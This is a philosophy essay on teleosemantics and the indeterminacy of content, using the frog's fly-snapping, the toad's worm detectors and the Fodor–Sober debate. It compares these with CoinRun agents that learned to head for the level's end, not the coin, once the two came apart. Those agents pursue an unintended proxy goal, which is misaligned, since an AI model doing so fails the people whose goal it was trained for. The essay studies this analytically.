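# What a learned goal is about when training cannot separate correlated features

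## What the frog detects and what the game agent learned to want

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind according to which what a mental state is about depends on what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured the underlying system for doing. The theories run into trouble when two features always occurred together in the system's past, because its record of success then fits more than one description of what it detects. Philosophers have argued over this problem since the 1980s, most often using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The flies in its pond are both food and small, dark, moving things, so whenever the frog's ancestors caught a fly, they caught all three.

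Machine learning has a similar case. Software agents learned to play a simple platform game by trial and error, earning a reward only when they touched a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the right-hand end would play the same way and earn the same reward. When researchers later moved the coin, many agents ran to the end without it.

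### The frog's optic nerve

Philosophers took the example of the frog from neurophysiology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) studied which features of a scene make single fibres of the optic nerve fire. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the retina with small spots of light. Lettvin's group also showed the frog things it might eat or flee, along with disks, rectangles and other shapes. They placed an electrode in the exposed nerve and a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of the eye. They attached small magnets to the objects and used a larger magnet outside the hemisphere to move them across its inner surface.

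Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. Some respond to sharp edges, moving or still, some to small dark objects with a curved outline, some to any moving edge, and some to a drop in the light. Philosophers care about the fibres for small dark objects, which Lettvin and colleagues named convexity detectors. Such a fibre fires when something dark, about three degrees across or less, moves into its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It responds more to jerky movement than to smooth movement. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object or to a change in the general lighting. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both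 together.

Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but their rule was to name a fibre after the quality of the stimulus that excites it most. That rule gives "small dark moving thing", so the 1959 paper already contains both descriptions that philosophers later argued over. The recordings are consistent with both. The fibres responded to a black disk on a magnet, as one would expect from either a detector of small dark things or a bug detector that a disk can fool. Lettvin and colleagues restricted their interpretation to the frog in their summary, but philosophers have since used the animal as a model for representation in general.

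The frog's behaviour matches what the fibres detect. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog chooses its food only by size and movement. It will starve surrounded by food that does not move, and it will leap at a bit of dangled meat or any other small moving object.

Philosophers simplify this to a single inner state, R, which small dark moving things trigger and which in turn triggers the tongue. The frogs in the experiment lay still, so the link from fibre to tongue is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Philosophers also add lead pellets from a BB gun. In Allen's telling, in *A Tale of Two Froggies*, frogs take pellets as readily as flies, and enough pellets could sink a frog. Snapping at a pellet does the frog no good, but it is harder to say whether the frog made a mistake. If R is about food, it was false when the pellet flew past, but if R is about small dark moving things,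 it was true and the frog was unlucky.

### The coin at the end of the level

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built the game, CoinRun, at the AI company OpenAI and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from reward, a number it receives depending on what happens. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that tended to lead to reward become more likely.

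The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level. A single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Hitting an obstacle kills the character immediately. The only reward is a fixed amount for touching the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to find out whether agents learn to play or merely memorise levels, so their game generates each level from a numerical seed, with widely varying layout and difficulty. They trained some agents on as few as 100 levels and others on a new level every time, about two million in all, then tested them on levels that none of them had seen. This design suits its purpose, but it cannot separate the coin from the end of the level. The same generator made the training and test levels, and it always puts the coin at the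 far right, so two million levels separate the two no better than 100 do. The level also stops as soon as the agent touches the coin, so the agent never has the coin while it can still run on.

The pairing was a design choice. In a companion game, CoinRun-Platforms, the same researchers scattered several coins over platforms, so an agent had to search for them and sometimes retrace its steps. An agent that simply headed right would have done badly.

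### Representation, content and function

A representation is a state inside a system, such as a pattern of nerve firing, that stands for something. Its content is what it conveys, and so determines what would make it true. Misrepresentation happens when a representation occurs but its content does not hold. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of glimpsing crumpled paper blowing down the street and taking it for a cat. Your mental state has the content "cat", but the thing you saw is paper.

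Error of this kind is hard to explain. According to what philosophers call the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. If crumpled paper causes the "cat" state, then that state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the apparent mistake is a correct report. On this theory, the frog's R means "fly or pellet or anything else that sets R off", so the frog can never be wrong. Anyone who wants to allow for mistakes needs a reason to count some causes and exclude others.

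Teleosemantics looks for that reason in biological function. Most of its defenders accept a selected-effect account, on which a thing's function is an effect that past things of its kind had and that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses that a thing keeps such a function even when it can no longer perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function comes from the history of pineal glands and not from what this one can do today. History thus supplies a standard that a thing can fail to meet, although nobody set that standard and it is only descriptive,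 implying no obligation on the gland's part.

Whether teleosemantics applies to a trained agent depends on what counts as selection. In evolution, organisms vary and some leave more descendants. In CoinRun, reward changes a single policy and nothing reproduces, so if selection requires reproduction, teleosemantics does not apply to the coin agent. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers accept individual learning as a source of functions, and on one proposal a process only has to keep some things and discard others, without copying any of them. On these looser views, the tendencies that reward strengthened and kept have functions in much the same sense as hearts do.

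### Basic teleosemantics on the frog

In *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, the philosopher Bergman (2021) sets out the simplest version of the theory before asking how worrying its results are. He says an entity falls under a "teleological norm" to do something, or to stand in some relation, if its ancestors' doing so helps explain why the lineage persisted and spread. He prefers "norm" to "function" because a representation can fall under a norm to occur only in certain conditions, and occurring in certain conditions is not really something the representation does.

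On basic teleosemantics, a representation R has the content p if and only if:

1. R falls under a teleological norm that requires R to occur only if p.
2. The norm gives each member of R's family a distinct condition of its own.

R's family consists of the other representations that the same mechanism can produce. In the frog, these are the states for targets in different positions. The second clause keeps background conditions out of the content by allowing in only what varies from one member of the family to another, such as the target's position. Oxygen was present for every successful R, since no ancestral frog ever caught a fly without it, but it was also present for every other member of the family, so R does not mean "there is oxygen".

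Three candidates for the R that goes with a position x satisfy both clauses. The first is "there is a fly at x". When ancestral frogs produced this state and a fly was at x, they caught the fly, and those catches help explain why frogs still have the mechanism. Each member of the family also has its own position. The second is "there is food at x". Flies helped only because they were nourishing, so the same history supports a norm that food be at x. The third is "there is a small dark moving thing at x". Frogs caught flies by producing states that went with small dark moving things, which helps explain how they got fed.

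"There is a pellet at x" fails as the content of the frog's signal. Even if some ancestor snapped at a pellet, doing so did not help the mechanism survive, so no norm requires a pellet.

The theory rules out "pellet" as the content of R, but whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented anything depends on which of the remaining contents R has. The dangled meat from the 1959 paper separates these candidates further, if the meat is small and dark and the frog can digest it.

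| What sets off R | R means "small dark moving thing" | R means "fly" | R means "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true | true |
| A bit of dangled meat | true | false | true |
| A pellet | true | false | false |

The problem arises even without pellets. Allen points out that frogs snap so indiscriminately that they must have swallowed inedible things long before BB guns existed, so in the ancestral pond what sets off the state already differed from what feeds the frog. Jerry Fodor, the best-known critic of teleosemantics, instead imagined a pond in which being a fly and being small, dark and moving always occur together, to argue that selection could not favour one description over the other.

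### From low content to high content

Karen Neander, a philosopher who defended one of the main versions of teleosemantics, observed that the remaining candidates form a series in which each serves the next. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. She called the candidates at the start of the series low content, which is close to the features that trigger the state, and those at the end high content, which is close to the benefit that made the response useful.

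Bergman, drawing on Manolo Martínez, says that low content makes R as likely as possible to be true when it occurs, while high content makes a true R as useful as possible to the frog. Suppose R occurs a hundred times, ninety-eight of them in response to a small dark moving thing, and sixty of those things are food. If R means "small dark moving thing", it is true 98 per cent of the time, but food is present in only about 61 per cent of those cases. If R means "food", it is true only 60 per cent of the time, but food is always present when it is true. Basic teleosemantics gives no reason to prefer either meaning, because both descriptions are part of the same explanation of how ancestral frogs got fed. Theorists who want a single answer have to add a principle, and they have added different ones.

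Philosophers call this the vertical problem and distinguish it from the distality problem. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, explains the difference with a toad, which has midbrain cells that become active when a worm passes. Neander thought this activity represents a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. Others think it represents a worm, or something edible. They all agree that the activity is about the thing on the ground in front of the toad, and the vertical problem is which property of that thing it represents. The distality problem is why the activity is about the thing on the ground rather than the worm-shaped pattern on the retina, through which the worm causes the activity. A mechanism whose function is to respond to worms also has the function of responding to these patterns, since it does the first by doing the second. Hardly anyone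 believes that toads represent patterns on their own retinas, but appealing to function alone does not rule it out.

### Three ways for features to go together

In the frog's case and the coin agent's case, features go together for different reasons, and it takes different interventions to separate them.

Sometimes one object has both properties. A fly, for example, is small and dark and is also food. Separating these properties requires an object that has only one of them, such as a pellet. Some properties can be separated in only one direction. Bergman notes that a low condition may be linked to a high one by cause or correlation, or the high condition may by its nature guarantee the low one. Every moving fly is a moving thing, so an experiment can easily include a moving thing that is not a moving fly, but not the reverse.

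Sometimes the correlated features are separate objects. The coin and the wall at the end of a CoinRun level occur together only because the level generator puts them together, and a small change to the program would separate them. Without that change, an agent can see both and could steer by either.

Sometimes two events are links in one causal chain. Light from the fly makes a pattern on the retina, the pattern causes R, R triggers the tongue, and the frog eats if the tongue catches the fly. Separating these events requires breaking the chain, for instance by showing the frog a moving dot on a screen or by letting the fly escape. In the game, the coin likewise causes its image on the screen, and touching the coin causes the reward.

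Garson describes the vertical problem as concerning properties of one object, and the distality problem as concerning links in a chain. The ambiguity between coin and wall is strictly neither, because the wall is not a property of the coin or a stage in the process by which the agent sees the coin. The ambiguity does resemble Neander's ordering in that successful agents got to the coin by running to the right-hand end, much as frogs got flies by chasing small dark things. But the frog's small dark thing is what feeds it, whereas reaching the wall never earned the agent a reward. An argument about which property of the fly matters will therefore need some reworking before it settles which object in the level matters. The coin also raises a vertical question of its own, since an agent drawn to it might be responding to its colour, its shape, or the combination.

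### Reporting and directing

So far we have treated R as a report, which can be true or false. Philosophers call such states descriptive, and beliefs are the standard example. Other states, such as desires and motor commands, are directive. They are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false, and their content is whatever would satisfy them. A state can also be both descriptive and directive. Ruth Millikan, another leading defender of teleosemantics, calls these states "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The frog's R is a natural candidate because it is a sign of something at x and sends the tongue to x.

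The question of what the coin agent wants concerns a directive state, because it asks what would satisfy the agent's goal. Part of the agent's network might respond to coins and to nothing else, yet the agent might still steer for the wall. An account of what it detects would therefore not by itself tell us what it is after. The literature on teleosemantics is of limited help here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* observe that it has mostly discussed descriptive states, although some work on directive ones exists.

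Basic teleosemantics asks in which conditions a descriptive state is supposed to occur. The natural adaptation for a directive state, such as a desire, is to ask which effects explain why the state, or the disposition to form it, has persisted. There are again several candidates. A desire for food leads to bodily movements, then to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients, and finally to greater fitness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each of these could pass for the effect that the desire exists to produce. In CoinRun, the corresponding series runs from moves on the screen to arrival at the right-hand end, contact with the coin, and the reward.

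The rules of CoinRun do not guarantee that training produces a goal state at all. The agent's policy might consist of habits, such as jumping at gaps and otherwise moving right, with no part that stands for an outcome. Any claim about what the agent wants would then have to rest on what its behaviour as a whole reliably brings about. Either way, the goal of reaching the end and the goal of getting the coin differ in some cases. If the coin sits halfway along the level and the agent runs past it to the wall, it satisfies the first goal but not the second.

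## Whether selection can separate features that always occur together

Fodor concluded from his imagined pond, where every small dark moving thing is a fly, that teleosemantics fails. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, replied that selection depends on causes, and that two features can always occur together even if only one of them plays a causal role. Sober's answer is right about hearts but helps less with frogs, because more than one of the rival features played a causal role there.

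### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the best-known early version of the argument in *A Theory of Content* (1990). When he returned to the frog in 2008 he had a bigger target, the theory of natural selection itself. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, grants for the sake of argument that frogs which eat flies leave more descendants, that snapping at flies is an adaptation, and that a snapping frog intends to catch something. He then asks whether the adaptation can tell us what it intends to catch. Applied to the frog, the argument runs as follows:

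1. What the snap aims at depends on what there was selection for.
2. "Selection for" does not allow us to swap terms that happen to apply to the same things.
3. Where the black dots in the pond are flies, snapping at black dots feeds a frog exactly as well as snapping at flies.
4. Any difference between selection for the one and selection for the other must therefore lie in what would have happened if flies and black dots had come apart.
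5. Only the intentions of a selecting agent, or laws about which traits win, could make claims of that kind true.
6. Natural selection has no intentions, and there are no such laws.
7. So the frog's history does not settle whether it snaps at flies or at black dots.

Premise 2 relies on the distinction between extensional and intensional contexts. In an extensional context, a true sentence stays true when you replace a term with another that picks out the same things. If you are standing next to the mayor, and the mayor is the town's dentist, then you are standing next to the town's dentist. In an intensional context, the replacement can make a true sentence false. You can believe that the mayor is honest without believing that the dentist is, if you don't know they are the same person. Fodor holds that plain selection is extensional. If selection keeps a mechanism that catches flies, and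 the flies are the black dots, then it keeps a mechanism that catches black dots. "Selection for" is more like belief, since selection for catching flies need not be selection for catching black dots, even in a pond where the flies are the black dots. An intention to catch a fly also differs from an intention to catch a black dot, so plain selection is too coarse to explain it.

Premise 4 concerns counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. If there was selection for snapping at flies, then in a pond where most of the dots were BB pellets, selection would have favoured only the frogs that snap just at flies, and not those that also snap at pellets. The frogs' actual pond was not like this, so Fodor asks what makes the claim true.

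A breeder's intentions could separate features that always occur together. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, so she ends up with both. She is still selecting for price, because she intends to get a good price, and she would have kept short-rooted zinnias if they had sold better. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor thinks that popular writing about Mother Nature and selfish genes hides this difference by implicitly treating natural selection as if it had them.

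A law would also separate the features, since it covers cases that never came up as well as those that did. But Fodor doubts that there are laws about which traits win, because whether a trait helps depends on almost everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green helps on a green background, unless the camouflage also hides the animal from its mates. Being big helps against some predators but makes it harder to run from others. He does not think that noise is hiding general rules. The world is full of both large and small animals, and he sees no more reason to accept a rule that large ones do better than a rule that small ones do.

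Fodor did not always rely on premise 2. According to Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), Fodor originally claimed that "selected for representing things as F" stays true when "F" is swapped for another term for the same things, which would make the phrase useless for fixing content. Shapiro replied that evolutionary biologists treat a representation as the solution to a problem, and that it is a solution only under some descriptions. Otherwise, he argued, the generalisations of foraging theory, which concerns how animals get their food, would be impossible. By 2008 Fodor agreed that the phrase resists such swaps, but he did not think that talk of problems helps, because an animal's "problem" can also be described in several ways. Something would have to pick the right description, which is what selection for was supposed to do.

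Fodor also saw that the argument covers learning. He remarks in a note that rewards, like natural selection, don't allow us to read off the cause of a response, because mental states with different contents can produce the same behaviour. The same is true of the coin agent. Unlike the pond, CoinRun had designers, who gave the reward for the coin, so on Fodor's own account there is a fact about what they were selecting for. But that fact is about the designers. The agent need not want the coin just because they wanted it to, as the grandmother's zinnias don't want to fetch a good price.

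### The same total under either description

Premise 3, that either kind of snap feeds the frog equally well, can be made exact. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* describes an imaginary creature called Democritus, with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby. Democritus then grabs the thing and eats it. Most such things are peaches, which are good for it. The question is whether the mechanism's function is to indicate peaches or to indicate orange round things.

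Martínez says that a mechanism indicates some feature F if it is more likely to be on when F is present than it is in general, and this is no accident. In symbols, P(on | F) > P(on). He then describes the mechanism's performance with two small tables of four numbers each. The indication profile gives the probability that the mechanism is on or off when F is present, and the probability that it is on or off when F is absent. The four cases are hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The fitness matrix gives what each of these is worth to the animal on average. Combining them yields the fitness contribution, the average benefit per event, where w stands for worth:

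FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on | F) + P(off | F) × w(off | F)] + P(not F) × [P(on | not F) × w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) × w(off | not F)]

Suppose a frog's detector switches on for every small dark moving thing and for nothing else. In 100 events, the frog meets a fly 80 times, a drifting speck 10 times, and no small dark moving thing 10 times. A snap at a fly is worth +5, a snap at a speck −1, and no snap 0. We can score these events in two ways.

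| | Scored as a fly detector | Scored as a detector of small dark moving things |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80, worth 5 each | 90, worth 4.33 each on average |
| Misses | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 10, worth −1 each | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 10, worth 0 | 10, worth 0 |
| Total | 390 | 390 |

In the formula, the fly description gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (−1) = 3.9 per event, and the other description gives 0.9 × 4.33 = 3.9. Martínez proves the same equality for peaches and orange round things. The same things happen to the frog under both descriptions, but the ten specks are errors under the fly description and successes with poor results under the other, where they lower the average value of a hit from 5 to 4.33.

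The equality holds because an average over 100 events does not depend on how we sort them into groups. It therefore holds even for descriptions that nobody would accept. If we score the frog as a detector of specks, it loses 10 points on its 10 hits and gains 400 on its 80 false alarms, which again makes 390. The detector also meets Martínez's condition for indicating specks, because it is on every time there is a speck and only 90 per cent of the time overall. A further clause in his definition of function excludes specks, because it requires the contribution from indicating F to be part of the explanation of why the animal has the mechanism. Responding to specks only harms the frog, so it does not help explain why the frog has the detector. Flies meet this requirement, and so do small dark moving things, since the frog caught flies by responding to them.

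Selection can still favor one detector over another if the population contains more than one. A detector that responded only to flies would avoid the ten bad snaps and score 400, an advantage of 10 points per 100 events. It could spread only if a mutation produced it and the better eyesight lowered the frog's score by less than those 10 points through extra nerve tissue or slower snaps. The advantage shrinks as specks become rarer. Fodor's pond has no specks, so a fly detector and a detector of small dark moving things would both score 400, and better eyesight would give no advantage even if it had no drawbacks.

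Which detector wins does not settle what that detector is about. Suppose the fly detector does arise but uses too many of the frog's resources, and the old detector survives. This result would not show whether the old detector is about flies or about small dark moving things. All of its benefit still came from flies, but a frog with the old detector cannot tell flies from specks.

The coin agents had no specks at all, so their reward gave seeking the coin no advantage over heading for the right-hand end.

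### Sorting by size and by colour

Sober's reply goes back to *The Nature of Selection* (1984), where he illustrated it with a child's toy. He describes the toy again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). It contains several discs with holes in them, large in the top disc and smaller further down, along with large red balls, medium-sized yellow balls and small green balls. If you shake it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle, and the green ones drop to the bottom.

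The balls at the bottom are all small and green, so there has been selection of small balls and of green balls. But there has been selection for smallness only, because their size let them through the holes and their colour had no effect. A small red ball would also have dropped, and a large green one would not. For organisms, Sober says there is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for a trait if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better.

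*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) explains Fodor's second premise. "Selection for" resists swapping one property for another that always occurs with it because it is a claim about causes, and claims about which property caused something always resist such swaps. In this toy the small balls are the green ones, but a ball dropped because it was small, not because it was green. A physiologist could make the same distinction between a heart's pumping and its thumping by asking what would happen to an animal whose heart thumped without pumping, and to one whose heart pumped in silence. Geneticists do the equivalent with genes that always occur together by disabling one, then the other, then both, and seeing which loss harms the animal. Scientists use their minds to run these experiments, but the causal facts they uncover do not depend on any mind.

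The toy also challenges premise 5, which says that only intentions or laws could make the counterfactuals true. Fodor discussed the toy in 2008, with round and square marbles. He accepted that it sorts by shape and explained this by how it is built. Sober took this concession to undercut the premise, because how a toy is built is neither an intention nor a law about selection. If a filter's structure can make it true that there was selection for shape, then the workings of hearts and predators can do the same for traits in the wild.

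Fodor and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, defended their argument in replies to critics written for the paperback of their 2010 book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher had read the book as denying that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes fitness. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call it preposterous to deny that there is such a fact, or that scientists can discover it. They say they object that Darwin's theory has no means of distinguishing the cause from the trait linked to it. Scientists can run experiments and examine the mechanism, whereas natural selection can respond only to how well a trait correlates with success, and two linked traits correlate with it equally.

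A theory of content can be true even if that complaint is correct. Teleosemantics requires a fact about which effects of a trait kept it in existence, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concede that there is one. Whether a general theory of evolution can explain that fact is a separate question. For instance, they allow that polar bears are white partly because whiteness hid them in the snow, but they classify this explanation as natural history.

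Their objection to Sober's definition is stronger. If "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes reproductive success, then saying there was selection for the trait because it causes reproductive success explains nothing. Sober accepts that the two are identical and thinks this is harmless, since nobody should expect a mechanism to connect a thing to itself. I think the explanation comes instead from his definition of an adaptation, which says that a trait evolved because there was selection for it, and that there was selection for it because it had some particular effect. "Hearts spread because they pumped blood" is still a substantial claim, since it would be false if hearts had spread for some other reason.

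The two sides also disagree about whether there are laws of selection. Sober points to R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. In a randomly mating population with too many males, where sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters. The model supports counterfactuals and mentions no particular species. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that a real law of trait evolution would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and every kind of environment, so they think such a law is very unlikely to exist. This dispute matters little for the frog, because it can be true that catching food kept the frogs in this pond alive even if no law covers all ponds.

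### Which of several causes

In Sober's examples, one feature causes the outcome and the feature that accompanies it has no effect. We can test whether the frog's case is similar by returning to the 100 events, keeping the frog the same, and changing one thing at a time about the 80 flies.

| Change to the 80 flies | Total over 100 events |
|---|---|
| None | 390 |
| They stop buzzing | 390 |
| They are other small dark insects, just as nourishing | 390 |
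| They are pale, so the detector misses them | −10 |
| They are still dark and moving, but worth no more than specks | −90 |

The flies' buzz is like the thumping of the heart. It always came with the flies but made no difference, because the detector works by sight, so Sober's test rules it out. The test also counts against "fly", at least if the word means a kind of insect and not just anything small, dark, moving and nourishing, since frogs would have done as well on another insect with the same properties. One might object that being a fly makes those properties occur together, and Martínez builds his own solution on facts of that sort.

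Two candidates remain, being small, dark and moving and being food, which are the two ends of Neander's series. If the flies had not been small, dark and moving, the frog would not have snapped, and if they had not been food, it would have gained nothing by snapping. The totals of −10 and −90 differ only because I subtracted one point for a wasted snap and nothing for a missed meal beyond the loss of the meal itself, so the difference is not a reason to prefer either property as the content.

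The main argument in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) is against using Sober's distinction to fix content. Sober's counterfactuals separate properties that caused an outcome from properties that did not, but the indeterminacy problem arises among properties that all caused it. Artiga counts being a fly among these causes, which the third row of the table makes doubtful, but the argument seems to me correct for "small dark moving thing" and "food". By Sober's own definition, there was selection both for responding to small dark moving things and for catching food.

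Many teleosemanticists had hoped that selection could separate features that always occur together. Their argument, called the target of selection argument, compares how strongly the frog's state is tied to each thing it might represent. If black dots had not been flies, the detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The state is therefore tied more strongly to flies than to black dots, so it means "fly", as Kim Sterelny concluded. Ruth Millikan and Shapiro used the same kind of argument to conclude that it means "food", because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect something else that was.

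This argument changes more than Sober's test, which alters the toy's balls but leaves its discs alone. It alters the flies and also gives the frog a new visual system to match, because with its present one the frog would starve among red triangles. Artiga objects that the answer then depends on facts unrelated to what a frog represents. Suppose flies had lacked the protein that makes them nourishing. Frogs might have evolved to hunt some other animal that contains it, or they might have kept eating flies and adapted their digestion to a different protein. Which would have happened depends on whether the other animals are poisonous or too fast, and on how easily a frog's brain can change. It is hard to believe that the content of a frog's signal today depends on how fast some other prey would have been.

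Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths attacked the same argument in 1995 by taking it further than its defenders wanted. If flies had been food but had not improved the frogs' chances of reproducing, there would have been no selection for catching them. On that reasoning, the frog's state is most strongly connected to whatever enhances fitness, so it means "fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that the same reasoning applies to every representation that selection produced, so they would all have this one content, including a bat's signal for a moth and a rabbit's signal for a hawk.

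Goode and Griffiths traced the mistake to a confusion of levels. Sober's test works for a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy, because warmth and weight are rival explanations of why bears have it. A warm, light coat would still have been favoured, but a heavy, cold one would not. Warmth and enhancing fitness are not rivals, because the coat enhances fitness by being warm. Treating them as rivals is like insisting that a machine which lets through only red balls must be sorting either by redness or by colour. In their view, the descriptions of the frog's target are not rivals either. A population geneticist would call it a "fitness-enhancing thing", an ecologist a "fly", and someone studying the frog's nervous system a "small dark moving thing". Goode and Griffiths called this indeterminacy genuine but harmless.

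Artiga thinks that Goode and Griffiths misapplied the distinction too. Sober's test cannot separate redness from colour because nothing can be red without being coloured. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, in a hot country for example, and a thing can be small, dark and moving without being food. The test can therefore be applied to the candidates for the frog, as in the table above. This is a good objection to Goode and Griffiths' explanation, but their conclusion that the candidates do not compete still holds, for a simpler reason. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, so showing that the match was a cause does not show that the oxygen was not. Likewise, the frog's meals needed prey that it could both see and digest.

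Artiga also objects that Goode and Griffiths make the content of the frog's state depend on the purposes of whoever is studying it, which abandons the attempt to explain content without presupposing minds. I think this is only half right. A geneticist and a neuroscientist can pick out different causes of the same success, and both causes existed before either studied them. But the step from "this was one of the causes" to "this is what the state means" does depend on their interests.

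Another way to keep both descriptions is to apply one to the mechanism and the other to the whole animal. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argued in 1997 that an evolved mechanism has two kinds of function, algorithmic and organismic. The algorithmic function determines what the mechanism itself represents, and the organismic function determines what the animal represents by having it. On a natural application to the frog, the detector represents small dark moving things and the frog represents food. Rowlands held that the descriptions conflict only if we take them as rival accounts of the same thing. This would explain why both seem right, but it does less to settle what the frog itself represents, which could still be "fly", "food" or "fitness-enhancing thing".

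Sober's test runs into trouble earlier with the coin agent than with the frog, because we have to know how the agent works before we can apply the test. We know what sets off the frog's detector because Lettvin and colleagues recorded from the nerve. But two coin agents could have identical training records even if one steers by the sight of the coin and the other simply heads for the right-hand end. The coin's position was one of the causes of the second agent's reward, because that agent would have got nothing if the coin had been off its route. The position made no difference to the first agent's reward, provided the agent could see the coin and get to it. So there is a fact about what brought each agent its reward, as Sober says there should be, and it differs between the two. But we cannot tell which agent we have trained from the record of levels and rewards, since it is the same for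 both.

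## First view: the content is the feature the detector responds to

The frog's prey was food, and it was also small, dark and moving. Both properties helped cause the frog's meals, so Sober's test could not choose between them. But only being small, dark and moving causes the frog's signal. A drifting speck triggers the signal even though it isn't food, while a pale fly is food but doesn't trigger it. Karen Neander's theory of content builds on this difference. On her theory, the signal means "small dark moving thing" because the frog's visual system has the function of responding to such things.

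A representation usually has a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that acts on it. In the frog, the producer is the pathway from the eye to the signal, and the consumer controls the tongue. Millikan thinks the consumer determines the representation's content, while Neander thinks the producer does. In Garson's summary, Neander holds that a state R is about C if and only if some mechanism has the function of producing R in response to C. She argued for low contents in the 1990s and developed this theory in a 2013 paper and in her book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). The theory covers perceptual states, not concepts.

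Everything an animal sees has many properties, so Neander needs a way to tell which of them a mechanism responds to. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out the test she uses. Suppose a worm crawls past a toad and a cell in the toad's brain fires. The cell responds to the worm's having property D, rather than property Q, if three things are true:

1. The worm's passing caused the cell to fire.
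2. If the passing thing had had D but not Q, the cell would still have fired.
3. If it had had Q but not D, the cell would not have fired.

This response is also a function if selection favoured past mechanisms for responding to D in the same way.

By this test, the frog's signal responds to small dark moving things, not to food. Sober's test concerns what made a difference to the frog's success, whereas Neander's concerns what made a difference to the signal. Her question has a single answer because it is narrower, so she needs a reason to think that the causes of the signal matter more to its content than the causes of success. She draws one reason from the science of vision and another from what we count as a mistake.

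### Stripes of black cardboard

Neander's main example is the common toad, which the neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began to study in the early 1960s. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how his group first treated the toad's brain as a black box. They moved black cardboard shapes around a toad at constant speed against a white background and counted how often it turned towards each shape in a fixed time, such as a minute. Starting from a small square, they lengthened the shape in the direction of travel, across that direction, or both ways at once, in steps from 2.5 to 40 millimetres.

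Lengthening the shape in the direction it moved made the toads turn towards it more often, up to a point. Lengthening it across that direction made them turn less often. Small squares attracted them and large ones made them back away. In the laboratory's jargon, a stripe moving along its own length is a "worm", and the same stripe moving at right angles to its length is an "anti-worm". Toads respond to how the shape lies relative to its movement, so a horizontal stripe becomes an anti-worm when it moves up or down. Most of what a toad eats fits the worm pattern, including beetles, woodlice and millipedes.

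Ewert's group then looked for cells with the same preferences but did not find them in the retina. The 1959 recordings had suggested that one class of fibres in the frog's optic nerve might detect bugs, but Ewert reports that later measurements by Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls refuted this. The cells that best matched the toad's behaviour, called T5.2 cells, were in the optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eye.

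The most telling recordings came from freely moving toads. When a stripe 2.5 millimetres wide and 20 long moved lengthwise, like a worm, a T5.2 cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. When the same stripe moved sideways, as an "anti-worm", the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. When an inattentive toad ignored the worm, the cell fired only weakly, but still more than it did for the anti-worm.

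The preference depends on inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus. When the experimenters destroyed part of that region, a T5.2 cell responded strongly to the anti-worm, and the toad turned towards the anti-worm as if it were prey.

Neander concluded from these results that T5.2 firing means that there is a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. The cells fire at cardboard of the right shape, which is neither a worm nor food, but not at food of the wrong shape. Toads respond the same way to some animals they do better to avoid. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, mentions a distasteful red earthworm that triggers both the cells and the attempt to catch it.

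On this theory, a toad that snaps at worm-shaped cardboard has represented it correctly. The toad with the damaged brain has made a mistake, because selection never favoured its visual system for producing T5.2 firing in response to a stripe moving sideways. So misrepresentation is possible on Neander's theory, but much less common than on a theory where the cells represent food.

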